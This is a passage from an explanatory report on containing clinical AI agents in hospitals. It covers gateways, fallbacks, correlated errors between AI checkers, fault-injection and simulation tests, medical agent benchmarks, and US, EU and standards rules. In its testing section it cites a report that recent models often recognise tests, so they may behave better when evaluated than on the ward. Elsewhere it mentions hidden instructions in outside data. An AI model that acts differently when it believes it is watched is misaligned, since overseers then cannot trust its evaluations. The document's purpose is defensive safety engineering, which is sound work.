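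A *source label* should show who or what wrote the entry, the software version, the evidence behind the entry, and who confirmed it. When an agent copies an entry, the record system should attach the original label automatically. The gateway can then trace the note, the allergy list and the letter to one recording and treat them as one piece of evidence. The patient's repeated account is harder to trace, so clinicians could ask "What happened when you took aspirin?" instead of "Are you allergic to aspirin?"

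*Separate write permissions* prevent a single agent from both creating a false fact and acting on it. The renewal agent needs to read allergies and write prescriptions, but not to write allergies. The scribe can draft a note but should have no access to the coded allergy list or to prescriptions. An error then has to get past at least two systems before it affects treatment, although the second may accept the first's output without checking it.

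Once staff find a wrong entry, they have to trace every copy and every decision that relied on it. Source labels let software follow the copies from one system to the next. The record should keep the false allergy, marked "entered in error", instead of deleting it. If the entry disappears, the other hospital's letter can bring it back at the next exchange of data, and no system will recognize it as the same mistake. Copies can also end up in research databases and in training data for later models. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that AI-written text persists across visits and into datasets, where repeated omissions can make disease look rarer than it is.

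Large-scale corrections are slow even without AI. In 2025, English health authorities asked 337 general practices to check up to 57,000 records with incorrect vaccination codes, according to Digital Health News' *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* (2025). Some records showed vaccines that patients had never received, so those patients would not get reminders. The government had found no evidence of harm. At four minutes a record, checking all 57,000 would take 3,800 hours.

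Correcting the record does not reverse a treatment that has already started. BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* describes Vicky Davies, who learned in October 2024 that she had type 2 diabetes and later took the maximum dose of metformin. Further tests in April 2025 showed no diabetes, and she assumed the drug had worked. Later that month she learned her earlier blood results might have been wrong. The treatment had hidden the error, because a successful drug would also have produced a normal result. According to Pulse Today, England recorded 10,000 more type 2 diabetes diagnoses in 2024 than expected, about 4% extra. Tracing therefore has to include prescriptions, referrals and messages to patients as well as copied text.

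### When two checks fail together

Separate software and careful labels give little protection if two systems make the same mistake. Suppose a hospital has two checks for wrong orders, and each misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of wrong orders (0.05 × 0.05) get past both checks, but if both checks miss the same orders, 5% do.

Engineers use the *beta factor*, written β, for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this model to AI auditors. If each check misses a share p of wrong orders,

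joint misses = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers misses that affect both checks at once, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With p = 0.05 and β = 0.30, the result is

0.30 × 0.05 + (0.70 × 0.05)² = 0.0150 + 0.0012 = 0.0162, or about 1.6%

That is more than six times as many misses as independence would predict, and nearly all of them come from the common cause. Adding a third check with the same weakness lowers the combined miss rate only to 1.5%, because it misses the same orders as the first two. Reducing β from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers the rate to 0.7% with only two checks.

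The error is larger when people multiply the failure rates of many safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the usual calculation, in which safeguards that each fail 1% of the time all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. That figure requires five safeguards that fail independently. If just 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause common to all five, they all fail at once in at least one of every thousand cases.

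Suppose the renewal agent makes ten wrong renewals a day, and a second copy of the same language model checks its orders. If the checker misses 5% of errors independently, one wrong renewal gets through every two days on average. But if 30% of the agent's errors have a cause that also misleads the checker, such as a misread abbreviation, the checker misses those three and 5% of the other seven. About 3.4 wrong renewals then get through every day, and each looks safer because the checker approved it.

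The 30% is an assumption, but several experiments have found that AI models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that, for programs written by AI, combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same problem in programs that different people had written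 to the same specification, which failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The obvious remedy is a checker from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps by having 15 models judge claims in five datasets. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

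joint errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one method of reading the models' internal signals, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. If two checks each miss 5% of errors, those correlations mean both would miss the same error 2.0% and 1.5% of the time. In the tests, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family. By the same calculation, replacing one of the two checks with a same-family checker that misses only 2.5% would lower joint misses to about 1.3%, so a more accurate checker can help more than an unrelated one. But the models in the study judged fixed general claims, and errors may correlate more when one model checks another's work.

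They also describe a way to find some joint errors without a pharmacist. The hospital can ask both models whether a patient's potassium is above the safe limit and, separately, whether it is at or below it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they are both wrong about the same question. This method misses joint errors when both models answer the two questions consistently but incorrectly, so it gives only a minimum count of joint errors.

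A checker is less likely to repeat the agent's errors if it uses a different method or different data. A gateway rule that compares a potassium value with a limit will not misread an abbreviation in a letter, though it can fail when the laboratory renames a field. Pharmacy dispensing records can reveal errors in a medication list, provided neither was compiled from the other. The checker should also decide without seeing the agent's explanation. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that AI judges do badly on elaborately written wrong answers, which in one setting raised the judges' rate of confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%.

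### The CrowdStrike outage

The common cause can also be software that nobody thinks of as part of the agent. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them by hand.

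*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports that internet scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of 1,098 affected services, 239 were directly involved in patient care. The scans covered only services visible from the internet and did not measure harm to patients. CrowdStrike disputed the findings, partly because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected hospitals used its software.

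An outage like this could disable the infusion agent, its gateway, the alarm system and the nurses' computers at once. Each might have a sound fallback that depends on one of the others. The 40 infusion patients would then need hourly glucose checks from nurses who could not open the record to find the preset rates. Each pump should therefore store its patient's preset rate, and nurses should have a printed list, updated every shift, of the patients under automatic control. The fallback alarm should sound from the pump as well as through the hospital network.

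The hospital can also update the gateway a day later than other computers, so that it can catch a faulty update before it reaches the gateway. If the update fixes a security flaw, the delay leaves the gateway open to attack for an extra day. For urgent fixes, the hospital could update a few gateway machines first and the rest an hour later.

### When isolation withholds needed information

Too much separation also harms patients. According to NHS North East London's *Action Required* (2025), a review by NHS England found that 5,261 people had not been invited to one or more screening programs, including those for breast, bowel and cervical cancer. Their registrations with general practices were incomplete. In some cases the practice had not sent a final confirmation, so the registration never reached the screening systems, according to Digital Health News' *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings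 missed due to IT oversight*. The health service discovered the problem only after a few patients asked why they had not been invited. Missing entries can be harder to notice than wrong ones because clinicians may have nothing to question.

The renewal agent faces the same risk if it can read only its own hospital's record. A patient on spironolactone may have received a potassium supplement from another hospital, and the combination can be dangerous. Broad read access and narrow write access make sense for most agents. The renewal agent can read outside medication lists and test results for patients with a request waiting, but it can write only prescriptions, and only through the gateway. Broad read access exposes the agent to more copied errors and hidden instructions, so source labels matter most for outside data.

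The infusion agent takes no instructions from other agents, but it needs to know when a patient starts a steroid. If another agent writes "raise insulin by 20% because of the steroid" in the chart, the infusion agent may follow that advice, in which case the two agents are no longer isolated. The gateway can instead supply the steroid's name, dose and time from the medication administration record, and withhold notes written by other agents. It should still pass on nurses' notes, because a remark that the patient has eaten nothing since morning may appear nowhere else.

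Staff who suspect a fault but have not found it can block the suspect agent's write access immediately and leave its read access open while they investigate, unless they think someone has taken control of it. Disconnecting the whole laboratory system would stop the bad data but would also leave 60 spironolactone requests a day without potassium results. If only the potassium field is suspect, the gateway can block that field and send those 60 requests to a pharmacist, who can telephone the laboratory for the results.

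## Testing the limits, triggers, fallbacks and isolation

An untested fallback may fail the first time a patient needs it. The pump may have no preset rate stored, or the alert may go to a nurse who changed wards last month. A hospital can find many such faults before the agent treats anyone by testing in stages, from the software alone to live cases that the agent cannot affect. For closed-loop devices, Gholami and colleagues recommend simulation, then real hardware attached to a simulated patient, then preclinical and clinical tests. An agent that acts through a health record also needs tests in a simulated record, and staff need to practice taking over from it.

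### What to measure

*Time to safe state* is measured from when the fault begins, not from when the trigger trips. Suppose a glucose sensor fails at 3:00, the pump switches to its preset rate at 3:16, and a nurse measures the patient's glucose at 3:24. Until 3:24 nobody knows whether the preset rate is safe for this patient, so the time to safe state is 24 minutes. The hospital should compare its slowest test runs with the time to harm, because an average can hide a dangerously slow run. If 99 runs take ten minutes and one takes three hours, the average is still under 12 minutes.

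A *missed trip* is a dangerous fault that doesn't trigger a fallback within the time allowed, and a *false trip* is a fallback without a fault. Testers divide missed trips by the number of faults they injected, and false trips by the hours of fault-free running. The *number of other systems affected* includes every record, agent or device that took in a wrong value or stopped working. To measure it, testers can enter a made-up allergy in a test patient's record and search for copies the next day.

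An agent that does nothing can score well on all of these, so testers also need to count completed tasks. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, injected faults into a simulated health record and tested a guard, software that checks what an agent reads and writes. In one set of tasks, the model Qwen3.5-9B left the record in a forbidden state in 12 of 435 runs without the guard and in none with it. But the guard also reduced successful runs from 481 of 732 to 297. It had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and the model kept repeating invalid requests.

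### Bench tests of the gateway

In a bench test, engineers send requests straight to the gateway, without the agent. For the infusion agent's limit of 8 units an hour, they would try 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, then 80, a negative number, a blank and a rate in milliliters. For the 24-hour budget, they would request insulin before and after midnight to check that the count does not restart.

Tests of shared limits need to send simultaneous requests. Suppose copies of the renewal agent share a limit of 100 dose changes a day and have used 99. If 50 copies each request one more at the same instant, exactly one request should pass. A gateway that reads the count and updates it in two separate steps may let several through, and a test that sends requests one at a time would not reveal this.

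Engineers use *mutation testing* to find gaps in the tests themselves. They put a deliberate error into the program, such as changing a limit from 8 to 80 or deleting the rule about old potassium results, and run the tests again. If every test still passes, none of them checks that rule.

Bench tests take minutes, so the hospital can repeat all of them after every change. They show whether the gateway enforces its rules as written, but not whether 8 units an hour is the right limit. Engineers should also log in with the agent's own credentials and try to reach the pump and the record directly; both attempts should fail. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, so an agent may behave better in a test than on the ward. The gateway therefore needs tests that do not depend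 on the agent's behavior.

### Simulation on virtual patients

A *virtual patient* is a set of equations that calculates how a body responds to treatment, with parameters that represent one person. The infusion agent sends an insulin rate, the equations calculate glucose five minutes later, a simulated sensor adds its usual error, and the agent receives the result. If the language model takes up to three seconds per decision, a simulated day of 288 decisions takes less than 15 minutes. The hospital can run many virtual patients at once.

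Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, describe four ways to generate a group of virtual patients, called a cohort:

- Build one virtual patient from each real person's measurements.
- Alter those patients, for example by adding heart failure to models of 24 real hearts.
- Estimate from real people how the numbers vary, and vary together, then draw new combinations.
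- Take ranges from published studies and usually draw each number separately.

The last method needs the least data, but it can produce impossible patients because it ignores the links between the numbers.

The UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, uses the third method for type 1 diabetes. Its 2008 version has 13 equations, 26 adjustable parameters and a cohort of 300 virtual patients. The FDA accepted simulation in place of animal studies before human trials of an artificial pancreas, which Gholami and colleagues take as a sign of how good such models have become. But the simulator represents people whose pumps deliver insulin under the skin, while the infusion agent delivers it into a vein, and many ward patients have infections or take steroids. The equations also don't produce nurses' notes. To test whether the agent detects a missed meal, testers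 have to write the note themselves and remove the meal from the simulation at the same time.

Researchers have two main ways to check whether a whole cohort of virtual patients is credible. If the virtual patients were built from real people, researchers can hold back part of each person's data and see whether the model predicts it. Otherwise they compare the whole cohort with a clinical study. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that cohorts often vary less than real patients do. In a safety test, this is worse than too much variation, because the missing patients are the extreme ones. Too much variation may be acceptable, since a few impossible patients only make the test harder. The cohort's averages can also match real data for the wrong reasons, so the models of the sensor, the pump and the patient each need a separate check.

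In one encouraging example, a simulation with more than 11,000 virtual hearts gave the same result as a clinical trial comparing two implanted defibrillators, even though that result had contradicted the trial's hypothesis. However, the simulation came after the trial, so it was not a forecast.

Chalumuri and colleagues show how a cohort can fall short. Their model calculates how blood volume, heart rate and blood pressure respond to bleeding and intravenous fluid. They fitted it to 27 data sets from 22 sheep, then created virtual animals by combining the parameters for blood volume from one data set with those for heart rate from another, and so on. There are four groups of parameters, each kept intact, which gives 27⁴, or 531,441, combinations. Averaging the parameters from three data sets at a time added nearly 20,000 more virtual animals.

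The researchers tested the method on 12 pigs, drawing up to 50,000 virtual animals for each. Only about 40% of these had physically possible results, and in a typical pig about 2% closely resembled the real animal. The range covered by those close matches included more than 96% of the measurements. Because the researchers used the same measurements to select the matches, this shows that the virtual cohort contained animals like the real ones, but not that the model could have predicted which one a pig would be.

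No virtual animal closely matched one pig, whose blood pressure stayed near 30 mmHg for two hours under anesthesia. The sheep had all been awake and none had responded that way, so sampling more virtual animals could not have produced a match.

The hardest test of containment replaces the agent with a short script that always requests the highest insulin rate the gateway will accept. If glucose falls below 4.0 mmol/L in any virtual patient, the limits and triggers have failed, however well the real agent behaves. The daily insulin budget alone gives little protection, since it allows ten hours at the maximum rate. The gateway has to detect falling glucose and switch to the fallback before the level drops below 4.0 mmol/L.

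### Real devices and injected faults

In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, a real device treats a simulated patient. For the infusion agent, a real pump could deliver fluid into a container on a scale. The computer simulating the patient would calculate glucose from the amount delivered, not the amount ordered, and send it to the gateway as a sensor signal. This reveals faults that a pure simulation leaves out, such as a blocked line, a pump that takes two minutes to restart, or two clocks that are out of sync. The test still relies on equations for the patient's physiology and does not involve a nurse.

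The rig is also the natural place for fault injection. The times below follow from the settings in earlier sections and are illustrative.

| Fault and how testers cause it | Expected response | Time allowed | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor: disconnect the signal | Pump switches to the preset rate; nurse gets an alert | 15 minutes after the last valid reading | Preset running by minute 16; a backup gets the alert if the nurse does not answer |
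| Frozen reading: repeat the last value while simulated glucose falls | Same as for a lost sensor | 25 minutes, when the sixth identical reading arrives | Preset running by minute 26; glucose never below 4.0 mmol/L |
| Duplicated order: send "set the rate to 5" again after a newer order for 2 | Gateway recognizes the identifier and does not act | Before the order reaches the pump | Pump stays at 2 units an hour |
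| Network cut: unplug the pump's connection | Pump follows its stored list of rates, then the preset, and sounds its own alarm | 15 minutes after the last message | Preset running by minute 16; no old order runs when the connection returns |
| Crashed model: stop the program in mid-decision | Gateway starts the preset and alerts the nurse | 10 minutes, or two missed decisions | A restarted agent cannot take control until a nurse enters a fingerstick result |
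| Conflicting weight: change 60 kg to 160 kg in the chart but not in the pharmacy record | Gateway calculates its limit from the lower weight and asks for a new measurement | Before the next rate change | No rate above the limit for 60 kg reaches the pump |
| False sensor: add 3 mmol/L to every reading, then enter a correct fingerstick | Gateway uses the lower value and stops automatic control | 5 minutes after the fingerstick | No rate based on the false reading after that |
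| Crashed gateway: switch it off | Pump accepts no orders from elsewhere, then follows its stored list and the preset | 15 minutes | The agent cannot reach the pump directly; the pump's alarm sounds |

The frozen-reading test would probably fail. If glucose is at 6.0 mmol/L and falling by 0.05 a minute, it reaches 4.75 before the sixth identical reading arrives. The insulin already given can lower it by another 0.75, to 4.0, even if the pump stops, but the preset rate keeps insulin flowing. When glucose was last falling, the hospital could instead set the trigger to fire on the fourth identical reading, ten minutes sooner, and stop the insulin until a nurse has measured the patient's glucose. Patients with steady glucose, whose readings may repeat by chance, would keep the slower trigger.

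Each fault needs testing at different moments, including the worst ones, because where it occurs can reverse a result. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, a brief service error often hit the guard's preliminary check, which absorbed it. When the researchers moved the error to the agent's actual request, the guard reduced GPT-OSS-20B's success rate by about 3 percentage points, although it had helped the same model in the main test.

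### How many clean trials are enough

If a fallback fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, the source of the 3/n limit used earlier for rare errors. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital needs about 4,700 trials in all.

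A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially strict, because at seven fallbacks a day, the ward would have a failed fallback about every five months.

Testing time depends on the kind of test. Three thousand trials of 20 minutes each take 1,000 hours on one hardware rig, or about six weeks of continuous running. Testing eight faults at 3,000 trials each would take 24,000 trials and nearly a year. The hospital can use several rigs, or run most trials in simulation and a few hundred on hardware to check that the results agree.

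The rule also assumes that trials are independent and run under the conditions that matter. Running the same fault 3,000 times on the same virtual patient mostly repeats one trial, and 50,000 virtual animals built from 22 sheep cannot represent 50,000 separate responses. Zhan and colleagues ran 127,861 evaluations but caution that these do not represent independent patients. Their main set of tasks covers only 100 patient groups.

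### Agents in a simulated health record

Testing the renewal agent requires a simulated record rather than a simulated body. Testers load a copy of the record software with invented or de-identified patients, let the agent place orders, and check what the record contains afterwards. Zhan and colleagues did this with small, freely available models and six kinds of fault, including outdated results, another patient's data and lost confirmations. The models failed in 32% to 68% of runs with a fault, on tasks they could complete without one. The guard raised success rates by 14 to 47 percentage points, but its effect on safety was mixed. Among 202 runs that required an action, unsafe record states fell from 67 to 5 for one model and rose from 125 to 174 for another.

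The lost confirmations came in two versions that looked identical to the agent. In one, the record had saved the order before the connection failed, and in the other it had not. An agent that simply tried again created 51 duplicates in 60 runs of the first version. The guard avoided duplicates by looking for the order in the record before repeating it. But when the record took a moment to display new orders, all four models tested with the guard failed in all 60 runs. A hospital should therefore measure how long its record takes to show a new order before relying on such a check.

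A single successful run is weak evidence about the next one. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small models each task five times with identical inputs. At a setting that allows varied output, the larger model placed orders in 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 the code, value or dose changed. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked every run as a failure, so its score did not show that the orders had changed. These rates may not apply to larger models, but testers should still repeat each task and compare the orders directly.

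They also need to test whatever grades the results. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted one clinical error in each of 416 copies of correct runs. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test. A stricter program that checked each step caught all 38, but missed every wrong drug or test code. Six language models acting as judges caught most of the wrong codes, but often missed false laboratory values in the agent's report. Combining the program with a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the errors. This result depended on giving the judges the record's responses. When they could read only the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs.

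### What current benchmarks test

The last two studies used MedAgentBench (2025), a benchmark in which agents look up data and place simple orders. According to *Medmarks* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 91% on a revised version and 98% with an added memory. But MedAgentBench never sends orders to its record server. It checks that each order is readable and returns a success message to the agent, so a high score doesn't show that the orders would have worked, or what would have happened if they had failed.

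Newer benchmarks are harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 long tasks from real consultations and checks the orders in the record afterwards. On its leaderboard, wrong or missing orders account for 19% of GPT-5.5's failed steps, and clinical reasoning errors account for 43%. A gateway could block some of the wrong orders but would not detect most reasoning errors. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates insurance approvals and care management. Success fell to 3.8% when agents did all the tasks in one continuous session, which is a good reason to start the renewal agent afresh for each request.

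*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models, but its agents analyze scans, tissue slides and records, and place no orders. Two other benchmarks come closer to testing containment. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates emergency care and gives a run no credit if the agent breaks any safety-critical rule, but the simulation has no delays, timeouts or repeated orders. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent refers a patient to a specialist when it should.

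| Benchmark | Main results | Does it test containment? |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, revised version | GPT-4.1: 91%, or 98% with memory | No, only task success |
| *PhysicianBench* | GPT-5.5: 46%, and 28% when all three runs must succeed | No, only task success |
| *HealthAgentBench* | Claude Opus 5.5: 57.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 50.7% | No, only task success |
| *χ-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6: 28.0% | No, only task success |
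| *HealthCraft* | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.8%, with safety-critical failures in 27.5% of runs; GPT-5.4: 12.6% and 34.0% | Partly: it counts unsafe actions but has no fallbacks |
| *GPAgentBench-2K* | Claude Opus 4.7: 70.0% of diagnoses right, 67.2% of needed referrals missed | Partly: it tests whether the agent stops itself |
| MedToolFault | Qwen3-8B with faults: 45% without the guard, 89% with it | Yes, for faults in reading and writing; small models only |

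Most of these scores come from models that newer ones have since replaced, so they probably understate what current agents can do. The referral results matter more for containment, because the model with the best diagnoses was among those that most often failed to refer patients who needed it. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer necessary referrals (40.3%) but referred 71.8% of the patients a general practitioner could have treated. Missed referrals are equivalent to missed trips and unnecessary referrals to false trips, and both support placing triggers outside the agent.

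A hospital could turn any benchmark that includes a working health record into a containment test. It would put its own gateway in front of the record and replace the agent with a script that attempts the most dangerous orders the agent's tools allow. The hospital would score the test by counting the harmful orders that reach the record and the other systems that copy them.

### Ward drills

None of these tests involves the nurse who has to answer the alert. For a drill, a trainer can connect a spare pump to a mannequin and cut the sensor signal without telling staff when. An observer records how long it takes someone to measure the glucose, and asks the nurse to say who is controlling the pump, what the preset rate is and when the next check is due. Some drills should take place while the named nurse is on a break, to see whether the alert reaches the backup, and some while the health record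 is down, to see whether anyone can find the printed list of preset rates.

A test on one mannequin cannot show whether the ward has enough nurses to check all 40 infusion patients every hour. To find out, the hospital can switch off automatic control for a planned two hours, with extra staff and a physician present, and count how many checks the regular staff complete on time.

For the renewal agent, trainers can load 600 invented requests, 200 of them urgent, into a copy of the queue. Two clinicians working eight hours each should finish all the urgent ones that day. If they don't, either the queue is in the wrong order or the estimate of four minutes per request is too low.

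Drills are too few to establish a low failure rate. After 20 successful drills, the true failure rate could still be about 14%. Staff may also respond faster to an unusual event while being observed than to the hundredth alarm of a night shift. Drills are best at finding plain mistakes, such as a wrong telephone number, and one drill is enough to find those.

### A silent trial on live cases

In a silent trial, the gateway only records the agent's orders, and clinicians decide the same live requests as usual without seeing what the agent ordered. This differs from physician review in a pilot like Utah's, where a doctor's approval puts the agent's order into effect.

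The trial gives the hospital its first realistic count of false trips and blocked orders, because real patients write unclear messages and real records contain gaps. It should last long enough to include a holiday weekend and at least one update to the laboratory system. The renewal agent receives 56,000 requests in four weeks, but only 1,680 are for spironolactone. Even if it gets every one of those orders right, its error rate for spironolactone could be as high as 1 in 560.

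When the agent and the clinician disagree, either may be wrong. Pharmacists can review both decisions without knowing which is the agent's, along with a random sample of cases in which the two agreed. Language-model judges could help select cases for review, but Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of actions contain an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

The recording can distort the trial in the same way that MedAgentBench distorts its tasks. If the gateway returns a success message for a prescription but the agent then finds nothing in the record, the agent may order the drug again, which it would not have done in normal use. To avoid this, the gateway can keep a private list of the agent's recorded orders and add them to what the agent reads.

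A silent trial of the infusion agent tests its individual decisions but not how well it would control glucose over a day. If the nurse sets 3 units an hour and the agent would have chosen 2, the next glucose reading reflects the nurse's 3. Engineers can build a virtual patient from the real one's data and rerun the day with the agent's rates, but the result is only as accurate as the virtual patient. The trial also cannot show whether a fallback protects patients, because the agent never controls the infusion.

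Before the trial starts, the hospital must decide what to do if the agent detects a danger that the clinician has missed, such as a high potassium result in a patient whose spironolactone was just renewed. Withholding the warning would protect the trial's comparison but leave the patient at risk. A pharmacist outside the trial can check such cases the same day and call the clinician, and the analysts can mark them so that the intervention does not count as the clinician's own decision.

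## What standards and laws require

A careful hospital would choose to run the tests described so far. A regulator's power to require them depends first on whether the agent is a medical device.

### When an agent is a medical device

In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, unless an exception applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created several exceptions. One is for administrative software such as billing and scheduling, and it probably covers most agents that request prior authorization. Another is for decision support that meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews:

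1. The software does not process a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The renewal agent's legal status can therefore depend on whether it has an "approve" button. With the button, the agent recommends a renewal to a clinician who can check the reasons, so it may qualify for the exception. If the button is removed, no professional receives a recommendation, and the agent is probably a device. The infusion agent is a device with or without such a button because it processes a sensor signal.

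FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance revised on January 6, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The main change concerns software that recommends a single option. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency now intends not to enforce device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it illustrates but does not define. This policy does not cover software that predicts a time-critical event, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained which decisions are time-critical. The guidance covers only tools for professionals and does not address AI specifically, so it helps little with an agent that writes to patients.

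### What the FDA is considering for agents

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA posed 26 questions in it and took comments until October 19.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes them as what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA examples in which autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting a set of orders for a clot-dissolving drug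 after a stroke. By the same reasoning, the renewal agent needs several ratings, since a wrong cholesterol tablet does much less harm than a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

A higher rating would call for more evidence. The maker would first run the device through benchmarks chosen from ten areas. Several of these match tests in the previous section:

- recognizing emergencies, with penalties for referring too many patients as well as too few
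- staying within its permitted task, even when someone tries to manipulate it
- calculating doses from weight and kidney function, and noticing implausible values
- giving consistent results when the same case is repeated
- for agents, planning within safe bounds, recognizing tool errors, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action

The maker would have to test the finished device as hospitals will use it, not just the language model, so the test would presumably include the device's gateway. A further stage, clinical confirmation, could include a silent trial, which the FDA calls "shadow deployment".

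These requirements may change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is still asking whether multi-step action, use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review justify extra oversight. Innolitics points out that the FDA's paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

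There is little precedent for autonomous AI agents in clinical care. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes an UpDoc device that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Both can be right if UpDoc had not begun selling the device. Its AI conducts the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines treatment under a clinician's supervision, so the clearance does not cover an agent that makes its own treatment decisions.

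### Standards for closed-loop devices and software

Compliance with technical standards is usually voluntary. When the FDA *recognizes* a standard, a manufacturer can cite compliance with it as part of the evidence for a device, which is easier than defending its own method. The FDA recognizes ISO 14971, the risk management standard used earlier to trace hazards to injuries, and two other standards relevant here.

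IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop devices, so it fits the infusion agent and its pump. The manufacturer must define a fallback mode, log the important variables, and test how the controller responds to disturbances such as a change in the patient's condition. If parts of the system communicate over a network, the manufacturer must also handle failures of that network. But the standard sets no limit on how fast glucose may change or how long a fallback may last. It does not fit the renewal agent, which has no device that measures and treats.

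The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends testing with simulated patients and real hardware, and studying whether users understand which mode the device is in and can take over. These recommendations are not binding, but a company that ignores them should expect questions when it applies for authorization.

IEC 62304 governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. Its 2015 amendment sorts software into classes A, B and C by the injury it could contribute to, with C for death or serious injury. When assigning a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so it cannot claim a lower class for a new agent by predicting that errors will be rare.

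Protection outside a piece of software can lower that software's class, but any software that provides the protection is classified by the hazard it controls. If the gateway prevents the infusion agent from causing a death, it must meet the class C requirements. For class C software, the manufacturer must also identify which parts need to be separated from each other and show that the separation works.

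The standard fits a purchased language model less well. It treats components that someone else developed as "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer has to specify what it needs from the component, record the exact version, and review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. Such a list is less useful for a language model than for a database program, because the model's errors can depend on how a patient words a message. The supplier may also change the model without involving the manufacturer. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer could describe a model's training data and known failures and commit to announcing updates.

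### Laws in Europe, England and the United States

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for a safe state. It requires that people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". AI that makes treatment decisions will usually be high-risk, because EU device rules require an independent body to assess it.

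The Act does not define "safe state", so a provider that thinks only of the software might consider a stopped insulin pump safe even when the patient still needs insulin. Article 14 concerns a person's ability to stop the system and does not mention automatic triggers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The means of achieving this "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a provider can choose another method.

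These articles do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply on August 2, 2027, but the amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the date to August 2, 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so the articles may not apply in their present form.

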